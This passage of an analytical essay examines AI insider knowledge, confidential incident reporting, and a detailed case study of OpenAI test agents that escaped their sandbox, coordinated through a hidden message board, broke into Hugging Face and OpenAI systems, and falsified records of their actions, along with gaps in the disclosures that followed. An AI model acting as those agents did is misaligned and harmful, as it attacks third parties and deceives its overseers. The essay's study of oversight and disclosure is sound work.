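One former company researcher attributed this to insiders having seen confident objections turn out to be false every couple of years. Others suggested that "deep believers" choose to work at these companies, and that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their models can do. Interviewees also said their colleagues tended to think as they did.

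Group opinion affects academics too. One PhD student said that a researcher who raised such scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a researcher at a frontier company thought academics feared for their funding. So the divide doesn't show which side has been swayed by its surroundings. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and those who enjoy talking about such scenarios were probably more willing to accept.

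Owning shares worth millions can bias an insider towards believing both that the models are very powerful and that her company is handling them well. Miles Brundage cited a wish to be less biased as one reason for leaving OpenAI. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings article by a venture capitalist, argues that technical staff have less incentive than executives to maximise the share price and may spot flaws sooner. But it also mentions pay packages of $5 million a year or more for standout researchers, which are still a large incentive.

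If private knowledge changed people's expectations a great deal, AI company employees should give noticeably different forecasts from everybody else, but their forecasts for the economy are similar. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The groups differed little compared with the disagreements inside each one, and the median member of every group expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. This is only weak evidence about danger, because economic forecasts also depend on how fast places like hospitals and law firms adopt AI, and an engineer learns little about that from using an unreleased model.

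Surveys on AI's effects more broadly do show a gap between experts and the public. In spring 2026, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. But the institute's experts include academics, economists and policy researchers as well as people from the industry, so the figures can't isolate the effect of working at a frontier developer.

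The same survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed in May, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's forecast was therefore already too low with more than seven months left in the year, and AI had nearly reached the experts' forecast. An Anthropic employee who had used Mythos might have forecast this better, but nobody scored Anthropic's employees separately.

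Outside experts have been too cautious about AI's progress in mathematics in particular. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave AI an average chance of about 9% of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and superforecasters gave it about 2%. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that include Navier-Stokes. AI did so in less than a year. Most of the panel's forecasts were also far more modest than the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

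Those heads have been wrong in the other direction. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and six months later this was far from true of the software industry as a whole. A few famous predictions aren't enough to show who judges better, since people remember the striking ones. They are even weaker evidence about danger, because someone can be right about how fast the models will improve and wrong about whether people will lose control of them.

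### Sealed forecasts

A fair test would ask company employees, outside researchers and superforecasters the same questions and score their forecasts. But an insider's forecast can itself reveal a secret. If 50 OpenAI researchers all thought it 95% likely that some model would pass a certain test by June, a rival who saw their forecasts would learn a good deal. So a trusted body could keep the forecasts sealed until each question had an answer, and then publish the average score for each group without naming anyone. The companies would have to agree, since the forecasts would draw on confidential information.

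The usual way to score a forecast is to square the difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, an 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. If outsiders updated their forecasts every month, the scores would measure Shlegeris's *n* directly. Suppose, with invented figures, that all the questions have answers by December and employees' January forecasts score 0.15 on average.

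| When outsiders made their forecasts | Their average score |
|---|---|
| January | 0.20 |
| February | 0.18 |
| March | 0.16 |
| April | 0.14 |

Outsiders would match the employees' January score about halfway between March and April, so the employees would have a lead of about 2.5 months. The organisers would have to leave out any question whose answer an employee's company could decide, such as the date of its next launch.

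The same scheme could help distinguish the effect of inside knowledge from the effect of hiring. Researchers about to join a frontier developer could seal one set of forecasts before they started and another three months later. If their first set already looked like those of their future colleagues, the companies were hiring people who thought that way. If the forecasts changed after they arrived, the scores would show whether new information had made them more accurate or whether they had only moved closer to their colleagues' forecasts.

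Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe early enough for the result to be useful, but employees could predict things that an auditor will later count, such as the share of planned safety tests their company finishes. If employees predicted that it would finish half, and outsiders who had read only the published safety reports predicted nearly all, the auditor's count would show which group to believe.

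## Does a promise of confidentiality bring out more information?

Sealed forecasts would work best if employees answered more honestly when nobody could trace the answers to them. Confidential incident reports and private exchanges between companies depend on the same assumption. Defenders of these channels say people admit more when they know it will stay private, while critics say the promise mostly helps companies keep information from the public. Researchers have measured some of these effects in aviation, hospitals, cybersecurity and ordinary workplaces, but hardly at all in AI.

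### Pilots and air traffic controllers

An abrupt change in Danish law makes the effect easier to see. Until 2001, a Danish air traffic controller who reported a mistake risked prosecution, and journalists could ask for the report. Parliament then passed a law that kept the reports strictly confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment, except after accidents or gross negligence. Controllers went from filing about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year under the new law.

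Danish airspace can't have become 60 times more dangerous in a year, so controllers had clearly been leaving many incidents unreported. But the same law also made it an offence not to report, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the duty.

NASA's reporting system for American aviation has grown more slowly, from about 400 reports a month in its early days to around 8,000 by the late 2010s. Growing trust probably explains some of this, but Americans also fly more than they did in 1976, pilots can now file online, and many airlines run safety programmes that pass their employees' reports on to NASA. Reports fell in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, which suggests that their number depends partly on how much people fly. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and navigation all contributed,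 so the decline doesn't show that the reports made flying safer.

Doubts about confidentiality seem to stop some people from reporting safety problems. Lyle and Siao (2021), in *Analysis of the differences in perceptions of safety reporting systems*, surveyed pilots at a major American airline and students on a university flying course. The two groups had seen similar numbers of safety problems, but the students reported fewer of them, and said this was partly because they worried about confidentiality. The students were also newer to aviation, which may explain part of the difference.

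Even a trusted reporting system gets more reports about some mistakes than others. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots. Confidential reporting helped airlines learn from incidents, but the gaps in reporting were worst for incidents caused by a pilot's poor decision. That is discouraging for AI, because the decision to cut the engineer's hacking test short was also a judgement, and the managers who made it may not think of it as an incident.

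### What hospital staff don't report

American hospitals provide a better measurement, because government inspectors counted the harm independently of staff reports. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2012) covers 780 patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records, and doctors reviewed those that suggested harm and found 302 events in which care had harmed a patient. The inspectors then asked each hospital whether its staff had reported these events.

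Hospitals responded to the inspectors about 293 of the events. Staff had reported 40 of these, or about 14%. They had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The true share reported may be somewhat higher, because the inspectors asked two years later and some hospitals may have lost records or preferred not to hand them over.

All 189 hospitals that responded had a reporting system, and the public could not read the reports. So confidentiality alone didn't bring out most of the harm. The administrators' explanations suggest why. They thought staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff usually reported but hadn't this time, perhaps because they were busy or assumed a colleague would. Staff had reported every patient's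 fall in the sample, because hospitals train them to, but only one of 17 events involving catheters.

The inspectors interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, none of which had a list of events that staff must report to the system. A nurse who doesn't realise that an infection is a reportable event won't report it, however well the hospital protects her.

But these explanations came from administrators, not from the nurses and doctors who stayed silent. A risk manager may not know that staff are afraid of their supervisors, or may know but not want to tell a federal inspector. The reports also went to the hospital, so the study can't show how many events staff would have reported to an outside body like NASA.

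The inspectors repeated the exercise with later patients. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) again found that many staff did not consider the events to be harm, or said it was not standard practice to record them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the inspectors traced 266 events. Hospitals had missed 49% of them and had definitely recorded about 35%. The inspectors couldn't tell whether hospitals had recorded the other 16%.

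The large increase from 14% may not mean that staff became much more forthcoming, because the later review also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other kinds of monitoring. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events* describes the results as similar to those of a decade earlier.

Compulsory reporting is incomplete too. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* looked at 94 events that hospitals had recorded internally. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to the authorities. They reported five, even though they knew about all 15. California's law on frontier AI also depends on developers reporting their own incidents. Unless somebody checks the developers' records, the state can't know whether they are reporting a third of their incidents or all of them.

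### A government exchange that relied on one partner

The amount of information people share can change a lot while the promise of confidentiality stays the same, as one cybersecurity program shows. Since 2016 the US government has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system through which companies and agencies exchange technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address. The system hides who sent each sign, and the legal protections that Congress passed in 2015 applied in every year in this table. The figures come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

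| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

An earlier audit, published in 2024, examined the collapse up to 2022. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the auditors blamed the fall in participants partly on the agency in charge, which had no plan for recruiting and keeping them and stopped promoting the system in May 2022 without explanation. At least one major organisation learned of the system only through its own research.

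The number of indicators, however, fell mainly because a federal agency that had been supplying about 9 million of them left in 2022. The agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into the shared one. Half the participants had left in 2021, but the number of indicators fell by less than a fifth that year. Only 15 more left in 2022, including the agency, and the number fell by over 90%.

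The recovery in 2024 also came from a single participant, a cybersecurity company that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without that company, the total for 2024 would have been about 1.5 million. The published total adds the collections together, so it apparently double-counts indicators that appear in both.

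Many participants had practical complaints. Organisations told the agency that they struggled to pick out the indicators relevant to their industry, and some security products didn't support the required format. Some evidence also supports the defenders of secrecy. Officials said that some federal agencies would share with other agencies but were reluctant to contribute to the collection that private companies could see.

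The 2015 Act's lapse in the autumn of 2025 offers a more direct test of whether the legal protections matter, because it accidentally removed them. The lapse ended on 12 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*. Weekly counts of what each participant shared before, during and after those six weeks could show whether the companies that reportedly stopped sharing were typical. One large contributor could hide the change in a single yearly total.

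### What workers wrote when the law let them

Critics of confidentiality agreements can cite a study of what happened when three American states weakened them. After the #MeToo movement exposed how companies had used such agreements to hide sexual harassment, new laws took effect in California and New Jersey in 2019 and in Illinois in 2020. The laws barred contracts that stopped workers from talking about unlawful conduct at work or, in New Jersey, about discrimination, retaliation and harassment, but employers could still protect trade secrets.

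Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. Reviews might have become harsher in 2019 for reasons unrelated to the new laws, so the researchers made two comparisons at once. They compared the three states that had changed their laws with states that had not, and industries where confidentiality agreements are common with industries where they are rarer. Such agreements cover about 70% of workers in professional and technical services but 41% in construction. If the laws mattered, reviews should have changed more in industries where the agreements are common, but only in the three states.

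The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the figures from the version published this year. The average rating fell by about 6%, or roughly a fifth of a star for an employer rated 3.5. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and people wrote about 8% more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros". Ratings fell mostly at employers that already had low ones, so readers could tell good workplaces from bad ones more easily.

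Workers also became less likely to hide details such as their job title (by about 20% in the 2022 version), presumably because they feared retaliation less. Those details help readers judge whether to believe a review.

Sockin and colleagues think it unlikely that reviews became harsher because workplaces had got worse, since the laws gave employers more reason to behave well. An early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, supports them, finding that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited the agreements. However, 20 to 30% of the effect on ratings seems to have come from publicity about confidentiality agreements around the time the laws passed.

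Glassdoor reviewers write about bosses and pay, while an AI engineer would be writing about matters her company has better reasons to protect. People also held back even though the reviews were anonymous, so an engineer speaking under her own name would probably hold back more.

These results are compatible with Denmark's. The Danish law hid the controllers' names and encouraged them to describe what had happened. A company's confidentiality agreement does almost the opposite, since everyone may know who the employee is but she can't describe what happened. People call both confidentiality, so a company can cite the success of aviation reporting to defend contracts that have little in common with it. The evidence supports hiding who gave the information much more than it supports hiding the information itself, although some federal agencies did share more readily with a smaller audience.

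### When reports rise and incidents fall

The number of AI incident reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report, so reports can rise even when incidents don't. A newspaper that learned of a 40% rise in reports would probably conclude that AI had become more dangerous, and it could easily be wrong. Suppose that a near miss is any case in which an AI agent exceeds its permissions without doing harm, and that one developer has these figures.

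| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Share that staff report | 20% | 35% | +75% |
| Reports | 200 | 280 | +40% |
| Tasks the agents carried out | 1 million | 2 million | +100% |
| Near misses per 1,000 tasks | 1.0 | 0.4 | −60% |

Incidents fell by 20%, but the share that was reported rose by 75%, so the number of reports rose by 40% (0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4). The agents also did twice as much work, so the chance that any one task went wrong fell by 60%. A reader who saw only the number of reports would wrongly conclude that incidents had become more common.

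The error can go the other way. If the company had fired somebody for filing a report, the share of near misses reported might have dropped to 10%. The 800 near misses would have produced 80 reports, and the company could have announced a 60% fall. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators said they had trouble interpreting their own figures, for example because a rise in reports could mean more harm or better reporting.

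Dividing reports by usage helps, and insurers are interested in doing it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes a method for plotting AI incidents against AI use. It also recommends that NIST, the federal standards agency, run a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's. But dividing by usage doesn't show how many incidents went unreported. In the example, reports per 1,000 tasks fell by only 30%, half the real improvement.

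Only a separate count can show what share of incidents staff report, which is why the hospital inspectors started from patients' records. Reviewers could start from a developer's logs in the same way. If they searched a random sample of logs and found 50 near misses, of which staff had reported ten, they would estimate that staff report 20%. With 200 reports in total, that implies about 1,000 near misses. But with only 50 in the sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, which implies a total of roughly 600 to 1,800. The reviewers would need to find several hundred near misses to tell a year with 1,000 from a year with 800.

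### What gets people to report

Protection from punishment has the strongest support, mainly because of the evidence from Denmark. It matters most when people report their own mistakes, and less in hospitals if the administrators are right that staff mostly didn't recognise the harm as something to report.

There is less evidence that the recipient of reports must have no stake in the matter. NASA took over American aviation's reports so early that there is no long earlier record for comparison, and NASA's neutrality did not attract most railroads to a similar scheme.

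The effort a reporting system demands can also limit its value. Administrators suspected that busy hospital staff skipped reports, and the cybersecurity exchange lost some of its usefulness because security products couldn't handle its format. But when reporting is automated, a single contributor can submit millions of entries, so easier reporting won't necessarily produce a more representative record.

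People also need to see that their reports are acted on. In *Trusting the Process*, Pierobon (2026) argues that voluntary reporting in aviation depends on people believing their reports will get a meaningful response. Hospitals gave their staff little reason to believe this. Of the 40 events reported in the 2012 review, 28 led to an investigation and only five to a change of policy. Nobody seems to have tested whether more changes would have brought more reports, but they very probably would have.

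The AI schemes offer different parts of this.

| Scheme | Protection from penalty | Recipient with no stake | Low effort | Visible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's system, for comparison | Yes, for small, honest mistakes | Yes | Yes | Alerts, a monthly bulletin and a public database |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members may use reports only for safety and security | No, the recipients are competitors | Unknown | Some guidance, mostly for members |
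| SAFE (draft) | None for companies that come forward | Promised, but companies are its members | No, members must file several reports over 90 days | Public accounts, with wide exceptions |
| FLARE-AI | Anonymity, but no legal protection | The reporter can choose one | Yes, six compulsory questions | Depends on the recipient |
| California's SB 53 | For employees, in some cases | No commercial stake, but the state can fine developers | Yes, a short description | A yearly summary from 2027 |

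None of the AI schemes matches NASA's on all four points. SAFE would place the greatest demands on its members while giving them the least protection, so it would probably receive few voluntary reports about anything embarrassing.

The hospital reviews suggest a fifth requirement, a clear list of what to report, which would also be the easiest to meet. SAFE's draft meets it fairly well, since it names specific events. Adding a few examples of events that involve no misbehaving model would help. If "a safety test that ended before its planned date" were among them, the engineer would at least know that her report was wanted.

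### Data that would settle it

AI developers are in a better position than hospitals to find out whether a scheme works, because software already records much of what their agents do. A scheme could publish four figures each year without naming any company:

1. how many reports it received, and how many tasks or tests the participating companies ran
2. what share of the incidents in a random sample of logs somebody had reported
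3. what share of all reports came from the largest contributor
4. how many reports led to a fix, and how long the fix took

The third figure would have shown readers that the cybersecurity exchange depended on one partner. With only about five developers, it might also reveal who the largest contributor was. In that case, the scheme could publish only whether that contributor's share was above one half.

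A scheme could test whether protection itself brings out more information by introducing it for one type of incident at a time. Suppose a safe harbour covered near misses during testing from the first year and added near misses during internal use in the second. If staff reported a larger share of testing near misses in the first year, and a larger share of internal-use near misses only in the second, the protection would be the most likely cause. If both shares rose in the first year, the cause would more likely be publicity or better training.

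A public register of planned tests would reveal shortened tests, which logs of what agents did wouldn't. If the register showed that developers had stopped 12 tests early over a year, and the scheme had received reports of three of them, insiders would have reported a quarter.

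## What is removed before the public sees it: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Even when insiders report a problem fully, the public may hear only part of it because someone edits the account before it is published. Outsiders can rarely tell how much was removed, since they never see the original. Two companies and two outside research groups described the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, some of them more than once, which gives readers a rare chance to compare versions and find out.

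OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which work through a task without a person guiding each step, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some of them got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to attack it.

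### Six accounts in six weeks

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, and that the company didn't know which model the system used. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July and added to its post on 28 and 29 July. On 5 August two of its employees gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

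On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR and Redwood Research, the non-profit that Buck Shlegeris runs, published a 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Date | Release | What it added | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
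| 16 July | Hugging Face's notice | An AI system had broken in | Which model, and whose |
| 21 July | OpenAI's admission | OpenAI's models did it during a test, with some safeguards off | How many agents took part, that they had exchanged messages, and any earlier warning |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI's update | The main model was a research prototype; agents had used accounts on four other services; METR and Redwood were investigating | The same three things |
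| 5 August | OpenAI's talk | Agents had been cooperating through an improvised message board since May; they had also broken into OpenAI's own systems | The number of agents, and any warning before July |
| 26 August | OpenAI's report | Warnings in late May and on 27 June; a detailed timeline | The number of agents, their exact instructions, the name of one affected company, and why staff let the tests continue in June |
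| 26 August | METR and Redwood's report | The number of agents, and how they reasoned and worked together | Nearly everything before 7 July and after 13 July, how OpenAI handled the warnings, and how it trained the main model |

The number of agents involved and when someone at OpenAI first noticed a problem are especially important for judging how serious the incident was. Neither was public until 26 August, and even then readers needed two reports, because the number appeared only in METR's and the warnings only in OpenAI's.

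### From one agent to 700

If one agent attacks a company, one test has gone wrong. If hundreds do it together, the barriers between the tests have failed too.

Hugging Face could see only what reached its own servers. It released a technical timeline in late July, which *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) called extremely detailed. But according to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026*, the timeline describes a single agent from a single run. That description was probably an honest reading of the evidence Hugging Face had.

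OpenAI had much better evidence. By its own later account, its staff spent the first hours of 20 July, the day before its admission, disabling 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. Somebody at OpenAI therefore probably knew by then that the agents had been communicating. OpenAI also helped Hugging Face with its timeline. OpenAI first mentioned the message board in public on 5 August.

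METR and Redwood reported that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI's report doesn't include these totals, although METR worked them out from records that OpenAI provided.

The total is still hard to interpret because METR says only that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so outsiders can't calculate the share that took part. 700 is 58% of 1,200, but it would be only 3.5% of 20,000. A reader who saw only the first percentage might conclude that most agents will join an attack if others invite them. Most of the agents outside the 1,200 may never have found the board.

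### The first warning moves back to May

In its admission on 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true, but OpenAI did not give the date of the alert, which came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI then learned that it was responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. A reader of only the admission could easily have thought that OpenAI had caught its own agents.

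The talk on 5 August revealed that the first warning came before the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), agents had overloaded an internal service in early July and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, found that the agents had compromised the service, fixed the flaw and resumed work, believing it had solved the problem.

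Three weeks later, OpenAI's report described two even earlier signs of the problem. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents using the message board and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and others reaching the internet without permission.

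This information also didn't reach everyone who needed it inside OpenAI. The company wrote that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its importance, although staff had identified it on 27 June. The people who wrote the July posts may not have known about the earlier warnings either, in which case the posts could have left them out without a lawyer or press officer removing anything. OpenAI didn't explain in either document why the late-May observation didn't reach the people who could have acted on it, and it was still reviewing its processes when it published the documents.

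OpenAI also worded its main admission in two ways on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary that they "should have". "Should have" is an admission of fault, while "could have" is closer to an observation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted the technical report's wording.

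### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. The other main terms were:

- OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.
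- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for.
- The investigators couldn't run the model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI said it had locked the model away from its own researchers too.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms.
- The investigators could print only thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Their private report to OpenAI had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others.

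OpenAI had a reason for each date. A model first gained administrator access to the service that hosted the message board on 26 June, and 13 July was the last day of significant attacks on Hugging Face. But the period between these dates excludes the late-May observation and the agents' most serious attack on OpenAI's own systems, on 19 July. The 27 June alert falls inside the period, but the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its investigation of the incident.

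Six of the seven questions resemble ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. The question was sensible, although the answer was likely to make the models look less alarming. The test's creators estimate that about 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and METR found that such tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat.

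Three questions from METR's earlier proposal were missing: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI discussed the third at length in its own report, but METR didn't see that report before publication and had not agreed to check it. CrowdStrike, a security company, also helped OpenAI confirm its main findings. But OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, an arrangement that often lets a company keep such work confidential.

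### How the investigators found the missing records

The investigators started with only a small part of the evidence, about 80 transcripts that each recorded what one agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI gave them about 200 more when they asked, and handed over the full contents of the message board late on what was supposed to be the last day.

They used messages from the board to check the transcripts for gaps. Of 100 picked at random, 15 concerned the attack, and they looked for the agents that had written them. Only three of the 15 were in their transcripts, though a more thorough search by OpenAI later found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. Hospital inspectors found unreported harm in a similar way, by starting from patients' records, but here both sets of records came from the organisation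 under investigation.

METR had asked for a fuller set of transcripts on 3 August. It offered to go ahead without one if it could tell readers about the gap, and OpenAI accepted because it thought collecting the rest would take too long. In its next draft, METR wrote that the transcripts contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts and invited the team back. The prospect of that sentence being published may have persuaded OpenAI to collect them.

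METR drew a new sample of 100 messages and could trace all but one to an agent in the larger set. Given the sample size, the true share of untraceable messages is probably no more than about 5%. Some transcripts were incomplete, so METR thinks it saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The extra data changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators discovered that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They would have missed this if they had finished on 31 July, as planned.

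The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the free credits paid for AI agents to do most of the reading. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. METR described this problem at length, though no redaction rule covers this kind of error.

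### Critics, METR and OpenAI

Critics objected first to how OpenAI released the news. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that companies usually publish such facts in writing, whereas OpenAI gave them in a talk. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told her he had asked OpenAI to release the agents' records with the sensitive parts removed. OpenAI later gave METR about 1,300 transcripts but published only excerpts.

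In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found the written report less technical than Hugging Face's. She noted that it left out code, the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at the conference, and the instructions the agents had received. Her complaint about the messages is only partly fair, because OpenAI included quite a few in the summary it published the same day as the report.

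The missing instructions matter more. The test comes with standard instructions that a company can use as they are or rewrite. If OpenAI used them unchanged, publishing them would have done it almost no harm, and if it rewrote them, readers would want to know how. OpenAI didn't answer Forlini's question about this. METR described the instructions without quoting them, and said they required each agent to use one permitted method and warned that it would fail if it used another. This makes it much less likely that OpenAI had told its agents to succeed by any means, which is probably the worst a suspicious reader would have imagined.

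OpenAI's main defence is that it was still finding out what had happened. It called the July findings preliminary and said it was publishing them early to help people who defend computer systems. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that, at the time of the talk, OpenAI staff were using AI to work through more than 7 billion logs. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company had accepted the conference's invitation because the incident was complex and the lessons were important to share. Publishing early inevitably means leaving things out, but that better explains the omission of the number of agents, which took METR weeks to establish, than the omission of the 27 June alert, which OpenAI's own staff had investigated at the time.

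METR itself raised a more serious problem in a footnote. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident, and they wrote that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages after OpenAI commented. METR stands by its substantive claims, says OpenAI was very forthcoming, and calls the exercise an excellent precedent for investigating such incidents.

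METR has good grounds for saying so. No law required OpenAI to invite anyone in, and it let the investigators question nine of its researchers. They also corrected OpenAI's original explanation, published in July, that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the test was marked. OpenAI's technical report still emphasised the search for answers, while its summary included both explanations. But a reader of METR's report can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR hadn't been thinking about future invitations.

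### Trade secrets, security, scope and embarrassment

Most of the information the public didn't get falls into four categories, and readers can detect some kinds of omission much more easily than others.

| Kind of omission | Example | Can readers tell that something is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | All but thirty excerpts of raw reasoning; details of how OpenAI trained the main model | Usually, because METR marked the gaps |
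| Security details | The name of one company whose customer's account the agents used | Often, if the writer uses a placeholder |
| Matters out of scope | OpenAI's response to the early warnings | Yes, if they read METR's list of exclusions |
| Embarrassment | The late-May observation, which OpenAI did not mention until 26 August | Only when a later account reveals it |

OpenAI gave intellectual property as its reason for most of the cuts that METR marked. It even had METR replace part of the name one agent had chosen for itself, presumably because the name contained a revealing number. Readers can see these gaps but can't check whether the reason is genuine. They have to rely on METR's redaction statement, in which METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

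Removing security details is easier to justify. OpenAI called the unnamed company "Organization 1", so readers know that it exists, and naming it might have harmed a business whose own systems the agents apparently hadn't damaged. Information can also be removed without a placeholder. In July OpenAI counted four accounts on four other services. Its August report discussed the two that the agents had relied on most and gave no total, so only readers who remembered the July update would notice the omission.

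METR's redaction statement covers only what was in scope. METR had agreed not to look into the ignored warnings, so it had no findings about them for OpenAI to redact. A reader who sees "redacted no additional information that was important" at the top of a 91-page report could easily assume that the statement covers the whole incident. METR names the main exclusions on the next page, but the full list comes about 20 pages into the report.

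Embarrassment is the hardest motive to prove. The late-May observation contained nothing that would have helped a rival build a model or an attacker break into one, so the remaining possible reasons for omitting it from the earlier accounts are embarrassment, fear of lawsuits and ignorance. Readers face the same difficulty as in Ronald Dye's model of disclosure, where a company may be silent because it is hiding something or because it has nothing to report. OpenAI did eventually publish the observation, along with the fact that agents had read 956 passwords and other secrets stored on its systems, so it wasn't determined to hide everything that made it look bad.

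Legal pressure may bring out more information. In the week of the August reports, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. A company can't choose which dates a subpoena covers, but investigators may keep what they receive secret for years.

METR could deal with part of the problem sooner by changing its questions. If the engineer's company invited METR in on the terms OpenAI used, and chose a period that began on launch day, the review would not cover the earlier decision to stop a ten-day test on day four. METR could then truthfully state that the company had removed nothing important, and readers would never learn that the test had been cut six days short. METR could make this much harder by also asking, with no limit on dates, when anyone at the company first noticed a problem and what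 they did about it.

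## Does the information that gets out change what the public believes?

Even if METR asked when somebody at a company first noticed a problem, and published the full answer, public opinion might not change at all. People would have to come across the report, understand it and trust whoever wrote it, and that didn't happen with at least one account of an AI incident that seemed accurate.

### Nine weeks on page 15

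*Let It Flow* (2025) is a long technical paper by a research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba about ROME, an AI agent that writes software. The abstract covers ROME's training and test scores. On page 15, the team reports that it met urgently early one morning because Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's own training servers.

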